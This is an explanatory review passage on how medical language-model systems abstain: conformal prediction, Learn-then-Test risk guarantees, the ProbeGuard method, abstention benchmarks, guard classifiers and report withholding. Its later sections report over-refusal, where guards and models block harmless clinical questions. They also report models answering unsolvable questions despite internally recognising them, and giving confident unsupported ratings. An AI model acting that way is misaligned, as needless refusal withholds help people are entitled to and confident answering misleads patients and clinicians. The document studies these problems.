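Conformal prediction returns a set of candidate answers and guarantees how often the set contains the true one. It needs a calibration set and a score for how badly a candidate answer fits a case. For a multiple-choice question, the score can be 1 minus the probability the model assigns to that option.

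Say a developer has n labelled questions and accepts that the set will miss the true answer in a share ε of cases. The developer scores the true answer to each question and sorts the scores. *PASC* (2026), a paper on systems that chain several language models, gives the standard recipe, which amounts to

q = the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − ε)⌉-th smallest calibration score

answer set for a new case x = every answer y whose score s(x, y) is at most q

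P(the set contains the true answer) ≥ 1 − ε

The half-brackets mean rounding up. With 99 questions and ε at 10%, q is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the set contains every option with a probability of at least 0.15. The set therefore contains two options when the model gives the four options probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, and only one when a single option has 0.93.

The proof relies on ranking the new case's score together with the 99 old ones. If the new case comes from the same source as the rest, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, and 90 of those places are at or below q. The formal condition is exchangeability, which means shuffling the cases would not change their joint distribution. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) also gives an upper bound, so set coverage with 99 calibration cases lies between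 90% and 91%. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) points out that the result holds for any underlying model. A poor model gets the same set coverage as a good one but with larger sets.

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) recommends prediction sets that are no larger than necessary and that grow when the model is less certain, because a set of every possible answer would always contain the true one but be useless. This suggests an obvious abstention rule, which is to answer when the set has one member and defer otherwise.

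The coverage guarantee does not limit the error rate of a system that answers only when the prediction set contains a single answer. Suppose that of 100 questions, 60 get a set of one answer and 40 get a larger set that includes the true answer. If 10 sets miss the true answer, set coverage is 90%, as guaranteed. But all 10 misses are among the 60 questions the system answers, so the error rate on those questions, called selective risk, is 10/60, or 17%. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, make the same distinction and argue that a system that returns one answer or none needs a limit on the error rate among the answers it returns.

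Conformal abstention calibrates the decision to answer. In the version Wang and colleagues describe, the score is the agreement among sampled answers, and one threshold applies to all questions. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) contrasts two related methods: conformal risk control, which limits the expected loss, and COIN, which limits the risk with high probability. If a hundred hospitals each calibrated their own threshold, an expected-loss guarantee would keep their average risk within the limit, but many of them might exceed it. With a guarantee that holds with 95% probability, at most about five would exceed it. The second kind is more useful to a hospital that will calibrate only once.

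### Learn-then-Test

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) obtains a high-probability guarantee by treating the choice of threshold as a series of statistical tests. The developer picks a risk limit r, an acceptable chance δ that the guarantee fails, and K candidate thresholds. Each test starts from the hypothesis that the threshold's true selective risk is above r, and the threshold qualifies only if the calibration cases provide enough evidence to reject that hypothesis.

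If n calibration cases pass a threshold and E of those answers are wrong, the test calculates how probable so few errors would be if the true error rate were exactly r:

p = P[Bin(n, r) ≤ E] = sum over k = 0 to E of C(n, k) × rᵏ × (1 − r)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here Bin(n, r) is the number of errors in n independent answers that each have probability r of being wrong, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k are wrong. A small p means that so few errors would be unlikely if the true error rate were at or above the limit. With 100 answers, four errors and a 10% limit, p is 0.024, so a single threshold would pass at δ = 5%.

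Testing many thresholds gives luck more chances. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of tests, so a threshold passes when

p ≤ δ ÷ K

With 20 thresholds, p has to be at most 0.0025. Four errors in 100 now fail, as do three (p = 0.008), while two pass (p = 0.0019). The developer then keeps the passing threshold with the highest coverage, and the result is

P(true selective risk ≤ r) ≥ 1 − δ

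Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe a less conservative alternative to the correction. The developer fixes an order in advance, usually from the strictest threshold to the loosest, tests each at the full δ and stops at the first failure. This works badly for abstention because only a few calibration cases pass the strictest thresholds, so one confident error among them can make the first test fail and leave no threshold accepted.

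Dong and Shinnou calculate an upper confidence bound on the error rate and accept the threshold if the bound is below the limit. With the exact (Clopper–Pearson) bound this is the same binomial test seen from the other side. They also offer a simpler bound, named after the statistician Hoeffding:

upper bound = E/n + √(ln(1/γ) ÷ 2n)

where γ is the permitted chance that the bound is too low. For four errors in 100 at γ = 5%, the exact bound is 8.9% and Hoeffding's is 16.2%, so the choice of formula decides whether the threshold passes a 10% limit. If no threshold passes, their method returns none and reports that the limit is unattainable. Anyone who copies it should follow the theorem, which sets γ to δ/K over a list of thresholds fixed in advance. The printed algorithm omits the division and tries every calibration score as a threshold, and the theorem does not cover that version.

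### How many labelled cases a guarantee takes

The best possible calibration result is no errors at all. The binomial sum then has one term, and a single threshold passes at 95% confidence when

(1 − r)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate among answered cases is below 10% takes 29 answered cases with no errors, because 0.9²⁹ is 0.047 and 0.9²⁸ is 0.052. A 1% limit takes 299. More cases are needed if one answer is wrong or if more candidate thresholds are tested.

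| Risk limit | No errors, one threshold | One error, one threshold | No errors, 20 thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 57 |
| 4% | 74 | 117 | 147 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 597 |

These counts include only answered cases, so a system that answers half its questions needs about twice as many labelled cases. For free-text answers, a clinician has to grade each one. The counts are also minimums because they assume no errors, and a good system will often make at least one. A model with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, would get through 299 cases without an error only 22% of the time, so the hospital would usually be unable to show from those cases that the model met the limit. One department could label enough cases to test the 4% limit in the cost example, but a limit of 0.1% would take about 3,000 error-free cases.

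### ProbeGuard, a medical example

*Unanimously Wrong*, a preprint by Wang and colleagues, proposes ProbeGuard, the fullest medical application of Learn-then-Test so far. ProbeGuard addresses cases where every sampled answer contains the same error, which checking for agreement between samples cannot detect. All its results come from multiple-choice questions and models with about 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

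ProbeGuard is added to an existing question-answering system that runs mainly on the open model Qwen3-8B. The system samples eight answers, each with a written rationale. If they disagree, it searches a medical library for evidence on the disputed points and samples eight more. It continues for up to eight rounds, stopping as soon as all eight answers agree. Later prompts include the model's earlier answers and an instruction to move towards lower entropy, so some of the agreement results from that instruction.

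Wang and colleagues found that 59% of MedQA questions got a unanimous vote in the first round, and 13.4% of those votes were wrong. The error rate for unanimous votes was 17.7% on the medical part of MMLU-Pro and 22.3% on MedMCQA, two other multiple-choice question sets. On the expert-level MedXpertQA, 29% of the votes were unanimous, and 79% of those were wrong. Unanimity was still a better sign of a correct answer than late agreement, since the error rate on MedQA rose to 58.2% for questions that took four rounds.

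ProbeGuard has two ways of examining a unanimous vote. The first looks at the reasons. If the model knows the answer, its eight rationales should rely on the same facts, and if it is repeating a misconception, each sample may improvise its own justification. A fixed rule extracts the concluding claim from each rationale, and an entailment model estimates the probability eᵢⱼ that claim i entails claim j. The score is

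average over all 28 pairs of min(eᵢⱼ, eⱼᵢ)

Taking the minimum requires support in both directions, as semantic entropy does for answers. Wang and colleagues call this measure rationale semantic entropy, but it rises with agreement, so it acts as a confidence score. Used alone, it had a weak AUROC of 0.587 on MedQA and 0.613 on MMLU-Pro.

The second is an experiment on the vote. The software prompts the model to write search queries for evidence against its own answer, retrieves up to eight documents, and has the model answer eight more times with these documents in the prompt. The software instructs the model to change its answer only if the evidence warrants it. The keep rate is the share of new answers that match the old one.

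In one question, a patient who had been in hospital for a week after a stroke developed a fever, a cough and signs of pneumonia. All eight sampled answers gave *Streptococcus pneumoniae* as the cause, which is the usual cause of pneumonia caught outside hospital. The counter-queries were about hospital-acquired pneumonia, and when the documents they retrieved were added to the prompt, all eight answers changed to *Staphylococcus aureus*, the correct answer.

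Such reversals were uncommon. On MedQA, the majority changed its answer in 14.0% of the wrong unanimous votes and 4.2% of the right ones. Control runs on the same 746 questions show that the counter-evidence caused most of these changes. The sceptical instruction without documents changed no votes, and unrelated documents changed 1.0% of the wrong ones. The counter-evidence with a neutral instruction changed 12.0% of the wrong votes and 3.6% of the right ones.

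Wrong votes changed at a higher rate than right ones, 14% against 4.2%. But there were only 100 wrong votes and 646 right ones, so 14 wrong votes changed compared with about 27 right ones, and roughly two thirds of the changed votes had been right. A changed vote is a reason for a clinician to look at the question, but a system that adopted the new answer would often replace a right one. The keep rate is somewhat more informative than the majority vote because it also reflects changes too small to flip the majority. Its AUROC on MedQA was 0.642, and adding it to the rationale score, after putting both on a common scale, gave 0.685.

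Wang and colleagues also built a score for all questions, unanimous or not, by fitting a regression to 34 features of the system's log, such as how often the leading answer changed. They compared its AUROC with those of simpler scores:

| Score | MedQA | MMLU-Pro medicine | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement in the last round | 0.512 | 0.504 | 0.507 |
| Agreement in the first round | 0.677 | 0.698 | 0.640 |
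| Entropy of the first-round answers | 0.681 | 0.703 | 0.641 |
| Average token log-probability | 0.400 | 0.474 | 0.534 |
| Stated confidence | 0.585 | 0.651 | not tested |
| P(True) | 0.602 | 0.644 | not tested |
| ProbeGuard's score for all questions | 0.696 | 0.704 | 0.659 |

Agreement in the last round predicts correctness no better than chance because the system keeps running rounds until it reaches agreement. ProbeGuard's score has the highest AUROC in every column, but it beats the entropy of the first eight answers by only 0.001 to 0.018, which by itself hardly justifies using it. On MMLU-Pro, that entropy had the better AURC (0.199 against 0.205).

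The case for ProbeGuard is stronger inside the unanimous layer, where any score based on votes gives every question the same value. But token log-probability, which takes little extra compute, had an AUROC of 0.680 there, almost the same as the probe and the rationales together, even though it was worse than chance on all MedQA questions. Combining all three gave 0.730. The probe took a median of 114 seconds per question, compared with 72 seconds for producing the answer, so a hospital with access to token probabilities might reasonably try those first.

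### Certifying the unanimous layer

No single threshold worked for all MedQA questions. Wang and colleagues used a simple quantile to set a threshold meant to keep the error rate within 10%, but the error rate on the test questions was 15.7%. Learn-then-Test avoided that mistake but could not certify a threshold at any limit from 5% to 20%. The pooled questions mix groups with very different error rates, and a score that is informative in one group may be constant in another.

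They therefore divided the questions into three groups before looking at any calibration data. They scored unanimous questions with the combined keep-rate and rationale score, and questions that reached agreement later by their average agreement over the rounds. The system always abstained on questions that never reached agreement. They used Learn-then-Test to test 20 thresholds in each of the first two groups. The correction covered all 40 tests, so each p-value had to be at most 0.05/40, or 0.00125.

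With a 15% limit on the error rate, the procedure certified an average of 55.3% of the unanimous layer over 50 random splits into calibration and test halves. The certified questions make up about 32% of MedQA. The error rate among released answers was 9.0%, and no split exceeded the limit.

This is less of an achievement than it sounds, because the unanimous layer's error rate was 13.4% before any abstention, already under the 15% limit. The calibration set was too small to prove that the limit was met without abstention. Half of the 746 questions is about 373, and at the average error rate about 50 of those would be wrong, which gives a p of roughly 0.2, far above the required 0.00125. Much of the abstention was therefore due to the small calibration set. The published averages imply that the procedure withheld about 45 of every 100 unanimous answers, and that about 36 of those 45 were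 right.

More data helped a good deal. After Wang and colleagues enlarged the calibration set with further unanimous questions from the same domain (n = 875), the procedure certified 89.2% of the layer at the 15% limit. It also certified a 10% limit for the first time, though for only 21.9% of the layer, with an observed error rate of 6.5%. The 10% result is stronger evidence that the score is useful, because that limit is below the layer's own error rate. Better models also helped. Without extra data, the procedure certified 41.0% of the layer at 10% for HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a medical reasoning model whose unanimous answers on MedQA were wrong only 6.2% of the time.

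Few hospitals would accept an error rate of 10 or 15% in advice to patients, and stronger models already make fewer errors than that on MedQA without abstaining. ProbeGuard shows that the statistical method works on medical questions. Nobody has yet tried it on free text or tested whether clinicians find its record of counter-evidence helpful.

### What the guarantee leaves out

A limit on selective risk applies to the released answers on average. A 10% limit holds if half of them have a 1% chance of being wrong and the other half a 19% chance, and a patient cannot tell from the guarantee which half their answer is in. The 95% confidence refers to the random draw of calibration cases. Up to one calibration set in twenty may produce a threshold that breaks the limit, and the hospital cannot tell whether its own set is one of these.

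Conformal prediction averages over cases in the same way. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) shows that the standard method is equivalent to an intercept-only regression, which gives everybody the same cutoff. The paper generalizes this to a method whose guarantees can depend on the case.

Subgroups can have higher error rates than the average. When Wang and colleagues broke down their certified answers by specialty, the error rate was 4.0% in endocrinology, 9.0% in cardiology and 19.1% in emergency medicine, which is over the 15% limit that the layer as a whole met. The emergency figure is imprecise because there were only 42 questions, but 26.2% of the unanimous emergency answers were wrong before abstention, about twice the average for the layer. The remedy is to calibrate each specialty separately, but Wang and colleagues had too few questions to do this. Using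 half the emergency questions for calibration would leave about 21, of which the system would answer about 12. Even if all 12 answers were correct, they would be too few to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is within the 15% limit.

The binomial test treats all errors as equally bad, so telling a patient to take methotrexate daily counts the same as naming the second-best antihistamine. Learn-then-Test also accepts losses anywhere between 0 and 1, so a hospital could count a dangerous error as 1 and a trivial one as 0.1. But the weighted average could still be low with a few dangerous errors among many harmless answers. Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to control several risks at once, which would let a hospital require at most 10% errors of any kind and at most 1% dangerous ones. The 1% limit would again require the 299 answered cases, with no dangerous error among them.

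Whichever loss function is used, the guarantee covers only what the graders counted as errors. If they marked only false statements, a reply that failed to recommend an urgent blood test would count as correct. The guarantee would then not cover omissions, which made up most of the severe errors found by Wu and colleagues.

All of these guarantees assume that new cases come from the same source as the calibration cases, an assumption that is easy to break. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) warns against quoting a certified risk bound without it. Dong and Shinnou's version requires the model and its sampling settings to stay fixed, so a vendor update would void the guarantee. An edited prompt or a change in the mix of patients would also void it. When Wang and colleagues pooled calibration questions from MedQA and MMLU-Pro, two fairly similar exams, the procedure could not certify anything.

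A system can try to detect unfamiliar cases and refuse them before any threshold applies. Hendrickx and colleagues call this novelty rejection, as opposed to ambiguity rejection, where the case is familiar but the right answer is unclear. Angelopoulos and colleagues built novelty rejection into a classifier of small photographs, which refused images that looked unfamiliar and gave a set of possible answers for the rest. They limited false alarms to 5% of familiar images, and the detector caught more than 99% of images from another collection. Only the false-alarm rate was guaranteed, because the 99% was measured on one kind of unfamiliar image and no calibration set can bound how many images of another kind would get through.

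## Do medical language models decline when they should?

A hospital could tell the model that it may decline to answer and let it decide when to do so, without using scores or thresholds. In most tests, models that were allowed to decline rarely did, even when the question lacked a fact they needed. The hospital could also screen each question before the model answers. Some screening tools catch nearly all harmful requests, but they also block some ordinary medical questions.

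### Adding an option to abstain

Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, built a benchmark, MedAbstain, from 1,007 MedQA questions and 1,000 from AMBOSS, a private collection of clinical reasoning questions. Each question has four versions:

- the original;
- the original with an option to abstain, at a random place among the answers;
- the question without its most important fact, which GPT-4.1-mini identified and removed;
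- the question without that fact and with the option to abstain.

The table shows how often some of the models abstained when prompted without worked examples or an instruction to reason step by step. The first column gives their accuracy on the original MedQA questions.

| Model | MedQA accuracy | Abstained, MedQA complete | Abstained, MedQA fact removed | Abstained, AMBOSS complete | Abstained, AMBOSS fact removed |
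|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.6% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Phi-4 | 69.1% | 1.3% | 3.3% | 1.4% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.5% | 7.6% | 13.2% | 7.6% | 10.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61.1% | 13.1% | 21.4% | 14.3% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 47.8% | 22.2% | 27.9% | 23.7% | 31.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.3% | 38.2% | 48.9% | 36.7% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 26.3% | 40.9% | 39.0% | 36.6% | 36.0% |
| GPT-4o | 67.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
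| GPT-4.1 | 82.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

If the models had detected that a fact was missing, they should have abstained much more often, but none of the abstention rates in the table rose by more than 11 percentage points. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, abstained on about 40% of the MedQA questions whether or not they were complete, so its abstentions did not indicate which questions lacked a fact. MedGemma-4B, which Google adapted for medicine, abstained on about 1% of the incomplete MedQA questions.

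The zeros for the GPT models may be an artefact, because the published tables also give these models a rate of zero on the versions that had no option to abstain, where most other models have a dash. The prompt may also have lowered all the abstention rates. It included a statement that one option was correct and an instruction to make a best effort to select it, with no mention of abstaining.

Removing a fact does not always make a question unanswerable. GPT-4.1 still chose the original answer to 69% of the edited MedQA questions. Machcha and colleagues therefore had human annotators review 49 of the edited questions, and they judged that an expert would abstain on 38. The Qwen models in this check abstained on 5 of those 38 (13%) and on 2 of the other 11. Most of their failures were answers to questions they should have declined, though the sample is small.

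Machcha and colleagues also measured uncertainty by the size of the conformal prediction set. They conclude that offering the option to abstain raised uncertainty far more than removing a fact did. This is true of the median model, but part of the increase occurs because the set has one more option to include. In one set of runs, GPT-4o-mini's sets contained all five options without the abstain option and all six with it. For some of the better models, removing a fact raised uncertainty more. GPT-4.1's average set on MedQA grew from 1.94 answers to 2.05 with the abstain option, and to 2.65 with the fact removed. The two effects can't be compared using abstention rates, because a model without the option can't abstain.

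Larger models did not abstain more reliably. Chain-of-thought prompting, which tells the model to reason step by step, made little difference to most models, but the prompt also told them to output only the option if they wished, so it is unclear how much they reasoned. Worked examples had little effect on the median model but large effects on some. On incomplete MedQA questions, they raised Qwen3-8B's abstention rate from 13% to 29% and lowered Qwen2.5-7B's from 49% to 22%. The examples for incomplete questions included some where abstaining was the right answer, and the examples for complete questions did not. Qwen3-8B may therefore have been imitating its examples rather than detecting that a fact was missing.

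### Wording, reasoning and newer models

*When Confidence Fails* (2026) describes a stricter test that replaced the correct answer with the option "insufficient information", making every other choice wrong. GPT-4o chose "insufficient information" in 38.2% of cases, the highest rate of any model in the test, and open models did so much less often. That rate is poor, but far above the zero that MedAbstain recorded for the same model.

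The wording of the abstain option may explain some of that gap. *CLEAR* (2026) tested 17 models with different phrasings of the option and found that the phrasing strongly affected how often they chose it, so an abstention rate reflects the prompt as well as the model. Frontier models had the largest drops. Many models abstained about as often as they would have by picking options at random, or less often.

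Training a model to reason at length seems to make it less likely to abstain. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that included questions with unknown answers, false premises or missing details. Reasoning training worsened abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, the fields it had covered. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. Most of these questions were not medical, but MedAbstain found a similar effect on medical questions. With its "thinking" mode on, Qwen3-14B answered more MedQA questions correctly but abstained on 19% of the incomplete ones, compared with 28% with the mode off.

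A model that fails to abstain may still contain the information it needs to do so. According to *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable, but they often answer unsolvable ones anyway. If this is also true of medical questions, a probe on the model's hidden states could detect unanswerable ones even when its text gives no sign of them.

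More recent models also rarely abstain on questions about real patient records. *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance* (2026) tested frontier models at two academic medical centres on 4,214 questions that staff answer from patients' charts for two national heart-disease registries. Overall accuracy was 89.6%, but it fell from 96.1% on simple yes-or-no questions to 62.0% on those that needed the most clinical reasoning. Although the models were instructed to abstain when unsure, their abstention rate rose with difficulty from just 0.2% to 4.9%. On questions with accuracy below 80%, the models found over 90% of the events that had happened, but more than 40% of the events they reported were wrong.

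In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians and models graded answers to clinical questions under a rubric with an instruction to abstain if they lacked the expertise. Physicians abstained more as the questions got harder, while the pattern varied among the models. According to the paper, the number of abstentions doesn't show whether they fall on the answers most likely to be wrong. For example, a model that abstained on a random 10% of questions would lower its coverage without improving its selective risk.

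### Answers that go beyond the evidence

A model may also answer without being given any evidence. The audit *Confident but unsupported* tested this by having five models from 2026 rate the risk of liver injury from 47 drugs from 0 to 100, on a form that let them abstain. Each model rated every drug three times from memory and three times from a packet of titles and abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical research.

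For 38 of the drugs, the packet had no direct evidence about liver injury, so the prompt required the model to abstain or call the risk uncertain. For the other nine, the model could answer but had to cite records in the packet.

| Model | Abstained when answering from memory (38 drugs without direct evidence) | Gave a definite risk level when the packet had direct evidence (9 drugs) |
|---|---|---|
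| GPT-5.5 | 33.3% | 88.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28.1% | 96.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.8% | 96.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15.8% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 5.3% | 25.9% |

With the packet, all five models abstained on all 38 drugs. This shows that they can follow a rule, in effect a hard guardrail applied by the software, but it is only weak evidence of their own judgement. The software had classified the abstracts, and the prompt stated how many counted as direct evidence and what to do if there were none.

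The packet also covered only 9 of the 14 drugs with direct evidence; a later PubMed search found evidence for the other five. A model's answer from memory about one of those five could have been right and well supported, even though the audit classed it as unsupported. Two experts reviewed 24 of the low-risk ratings that models had given from memory. One found no inappropriate reassurance, and the other found it in three ratings. In one of these, a model gave the blood-pressure drug aliskiren a risk score of zero with high confidence. The expert accepted the low-risk category but objected to the certainty.

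In a follow-up with DeepSeek and Qwen, a stronger instruction about uncertainty made the models abstain more often when answering from memory, but they still rated some drugs with known liver risks as low-risk. They abstained much more often when given the abstracts without the software's classification. This suggests that developers would do better to give a model evidence, and a rule for when evidence is missing, than to tell it to be careful. The rule can also make a model too cautious. Qwen3.6-35B did not abstain on any of the nine drugs with direct evidence, but it called the risk "uncertain" in about three quarters of its answers.

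### Asking for the missing fact

Abstaining is often the wrong response to a missing fact, because the patient may be able to supply it. In the earlier example, the patient who asked for a COVID-19 antiviral could probably say when the symptoms began. But a patient cannot resolve conflicting test results, so a clinician has to look at them.

In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) replace the choice between answering and abstaining with three actions: give a diagnosis, ask for more information, or defer to a clinician. They gave a Qwen, a Gemini and a GPT model the same 200 partial cases from DDXPlus, a set of synthetic patients, without labels showing how complete the evidence was. In 137 cases, the models did not all choose the same action. A test that allowed only answers and abstentions would have hidden some of this disagreement, because it would have counted both questions and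 deferrals as abstentions.

Yang and Wu also compared how information chosen for the case and random information affected Qwen. The chosen information had a clearer effect on whether the model went on to make a diagnosis than on whether the diagnosis was right. Asking a question may therefore make a model more likely to answer without making it much more accurate.

MediQ, a benchmark from 2024, tests how models ask questions over a whole consultation. The model starts with part of a case and decides at each turn, based on an estimate of its confidence, whether to ask the patient another question or give its answer. The developers had the model write out its reasons and combined several samples to improve this estimate. These methods share the weakness of the agreement scores described earlier, because a model that makes the same mistake in every sample will stop asking too soon.

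*KnowGuard* (2025) instead bases the decision on evidence from outside the model. It uses a knowledge graph, a network that links medical concepts by relationships such as "causes" or "treats". The graph draws on more than 300 World Health Organization guidelines and contains about 22,000 concepts and over 100,000 relationships. The system checks whether this evidence is enough to answer and, if not, continues the consultation.

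For the woman on methotrexate, such a graph might link the drug to bone marrow suppression, and bone marrow suppression to fever and a low blood count. The missing blood count would then be a reason for the model not to answer yet, even if it was confident that she needed only a throat swab. But a graph can reveal missing information only if the guidelines cover the subject.

The researchers tested KnowGuard on MedQA and two other question sets, which they converted into consultations. They compared it with simpler methods, such as a yes-or-no decision about whether to abstain, a confidence rating from 1 to 5, and searching full documents. Wang and colleagues list KnowGuard among the methods with no risk guarantee, so a hospital would still need labelled cases to measure how often its answers are wrong.

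### Screening questions before generation

A system can also use the question alone to determine whether to decline, before the model writes anything. This saves the computation needed to generate an answer that the system would withhold, and it leaves no draft to influence the clinician who takes over.

*Energy Landscapes Enable Reliable Abstention in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Healthcare* (2025) describes a screen of this kind, mainly for women's health, that is a form of the novelty rejection described earlier. The system converts each question into an embedding, from which a trained model computes a number called the question's energy. Training lowers the energy of questions like those that clinical guidelines cover and raises the energy of others. The language model answers low-energy questions with the help of retrieved documents, while the system abstains on high-energy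 questions or passes them on.

*The Energy to Say No*, a workshop paper on the method, compares it with confidence from softmax, the usual way of turning a classifier's outputs into probabilities. The method detected out-of-scope questions with an AUROC of 0.946 on the hardest of three test sets and 0.977 on the easiest, compared with 0.895 and 0.937 for softmax. The best results required training on both out-of-scope questions that were close to the guideline questions and ones that were obviously different.

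Despite the high AUROC, the false-positive rate on the hardest set was 41.3% at a true-positive rate of 95%, compared with 69.4% for softmax. If "positive" means a question the system accepts, as it usually does in this field, a threshold that accepts 95% of suitable questions would also accept about four in ten unsuitable ones. The screen also cannot predict whether the model will answer a familiar question correctly.

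Guard classifiers, usually small language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe, screen for harmful requests rather than unfamiliar ones. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, tested four of them on 1,100 high-risk medical queries and 1,000 benign questions from MedQA. The high-risk queries covered ten categories, including covert poisoning and deliberate overdose. About 40% of these queries presented the request as professional or forensic work.

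| Guard classifier | High-risk queries blocked | Benign questions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3-1B | 98.6% | 7.4% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 98.5% | 5.3% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-3B | 97.5% | 3.8% |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 46.0% | 0.2% |

These figures are approximate because the paper's numbers are inconsistent. Its appendix gives lower rates of wrongly blocked questions, 6.4% for Llama Guard and 1.3% for ShieldGemma. The paper also reports that ShieldGemma blocked 1,044 of the 1,100 high-risk queries, which would be 94.9%.

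When harmful requests are rare, even a modest rate of false blocks can mean that most blocked messages are harmless. If a hypothetical patient portal received 10,000 messages a day, ten of them harmful, Llama Guard would block nearly all ten and about 740 harmless messages at the rates in the table. The real number of false blocks could be higher or lower because exam questions differ from patients' messages. The paper's examples of wrongly blocked questions concern palliative care, sedation in intensive care and toxicology, where safe and dangerous requests use the same words.

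Li and colleagues also found that, without a guard, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe content in response to 1.6% of the high-risk queries, and its replies scored 96.2 out of 100 for safe helpfulness. To score well, a reply had to leave out harmful details and still give useful clinical guidance. With Llama Guard in front of the model, unsafe replies fell to 0.1%, but safe helpfulness fell to 1.3. The guard prevented about 17 unsafe replies among 1,100 queries, but it also removed nearly all the useful ones. GPT-5-mini scored the replies, and its judgements of whether a reply was unsafe matched human judgements 91% of the time on a sample of 200 queries.

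The loss came from the standard refusal the system sent whenever the guard blocked a query. Someone asking about an overdose may be thinking of taking one, and without the guard the model might have directed them to help. A refusal that included numbers for a crisis line and a poison centre would probably have scored better. The case for a guard is also stronger when the model is less safe. Mistral-7B-Instruct gave unsafe content in 38.9% of cases without the guard and 0.1% with it.

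### Refusing what was safe to answer

Blocking a harmless question is an example of over-refusal, which means declining a request that the system could have answered safely. Researchers measure it with prompts that sound dangerous but are not. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses 962 prompts from a collection called OR-Bench and 214 from another called XSTest. A separate model labels each reply as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal. For each collection, the measure is

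over-refusal rate = (direct refusals + indirect refusals) ÷ harmless prompts scored

A measure of refusal has to include indirect refusals, because a reply can avoid a question without explicitly refusing, for example by only recommending a visit to the doctor. Even such a measure may miss a partial answer. The replies about alprazolam in Gringras's benchmark included sound warnings but left out the tapering schedule, and a classifier might label them as answers. A grader needs to know what a good answer should contain to detect the omission.

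A model that answers every request has an over-refusal rate of zero, so over-refusal tests should be paired with tests on harmful prompts. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark on biological risks, reviews several tests that combine the two. One of them, OR-Bench, compared 32 models and found that those that blocked more toxic prompts also rejected more harmless ones. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found the same pattern, with a rank correlation of 0.836, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the models identically. The Qwen 3.5 models scored 98 to 99% for safety but complied with only 78 to 84% of the harmless prompts.

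This trade-off may not be inevitable. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models for controlling a care robot. On average, they refused 11.9% of harmless instructions, and over-refusal did not correlate significantly with safety violations (−0.099). The Claude, GPT-5 and better Gemini models had the fewest violations, yet refused no more harmless instructions than much less safe models. Harmful and harmless instructions may be easier to tell apart in robot control than in the general prompts of SSP-Bench, which covered subjects such as politics and discrimination.

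Clinical models can also over-refuse by choosing the wrong label. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026) examined advice for molecular tumour boards, meetings where specialists choose cancer treatments based on a tumour's genetics. In 60 cases, the correct label was "partially supported" because the evidence supported a drug but an oncologist had to review it, for instance when the patient was very frail. Two versions of a GPT-4o system missed this label in 59 and 60 of the 60 cases, although the prompt defined it. The study calls all of these errors over-refusals, but its definition also includes cases labelled "supported". Labelling a case "supported" is the opposite error, because it removes the warning that an oncologist should review the drug.

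A developer could try to avoid both errors by prompting the model to check whether it has enough evidence before it answers. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) compared such a prompt with a standard one, mainly on real questions from physicians. As the title indicates, the improvement in safety depended on who judged the answers, and the loss of helpfulness depended on the model.

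## What can be withheld from a long report or summary?

The answer to a multiple-choice question is a single letter, so a system can only release or withhold it. A radiology report, however, can have nine correct sentences and a tenth that wrongly rules out a collapsed lung. A longer report is also more likely to contain an error. If each of ten sentences independently had a 98% chance of being right, all ten would be right only 82% of the time.

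A system can withhold the whole report, delete a sentence, or delete a single claim. Withholding the whole report because of one bad sentence discards the good ones too, and a radiologist has to start from scratch. Deleting a sentence keeps the others, but a sentence like "The heart is enlarged and the lungs are clear" contains two claims, and perhaps only one is false. Deleting single claims removes the least text, but software has to split the report into claims correctly and score each one. It is also the hardest kind of abstention for a reader to notice, because a report with a missing claim can look complete.

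A long report or summary has no single correct version. Two good reports on the same X-ray may differ in wording, order and detail, so developers have to define what makes a report acceptable.

### Withholding the whole report

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Consistency-Based Uncertainty Quantification for Factuality in Radiology Report Generation*, applied selective generation to chest X-rays. Their system has a model write one report, samples ten more from the same image and measures how far they agree. They argue that methods like semantic entropy work poorly here, because long reports all look similar and general entailment models miss distinctions that matter in radiology. They compare reports with GREEN instead, an automatic measure that matches the findings in two reports and counts the errors. The score is

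uncertainty = average over the sampled reports of [1 − GREEN(original report, sampled report)]

In a test on MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays with radiologists' reports, withholding the most uncertain 20% of generated reports raised the average GREEN score of the rest by 10% for one model and 9.2% for another. These are relative gains in a similarity score, so they don't show how many dangerous reports the system withheld.

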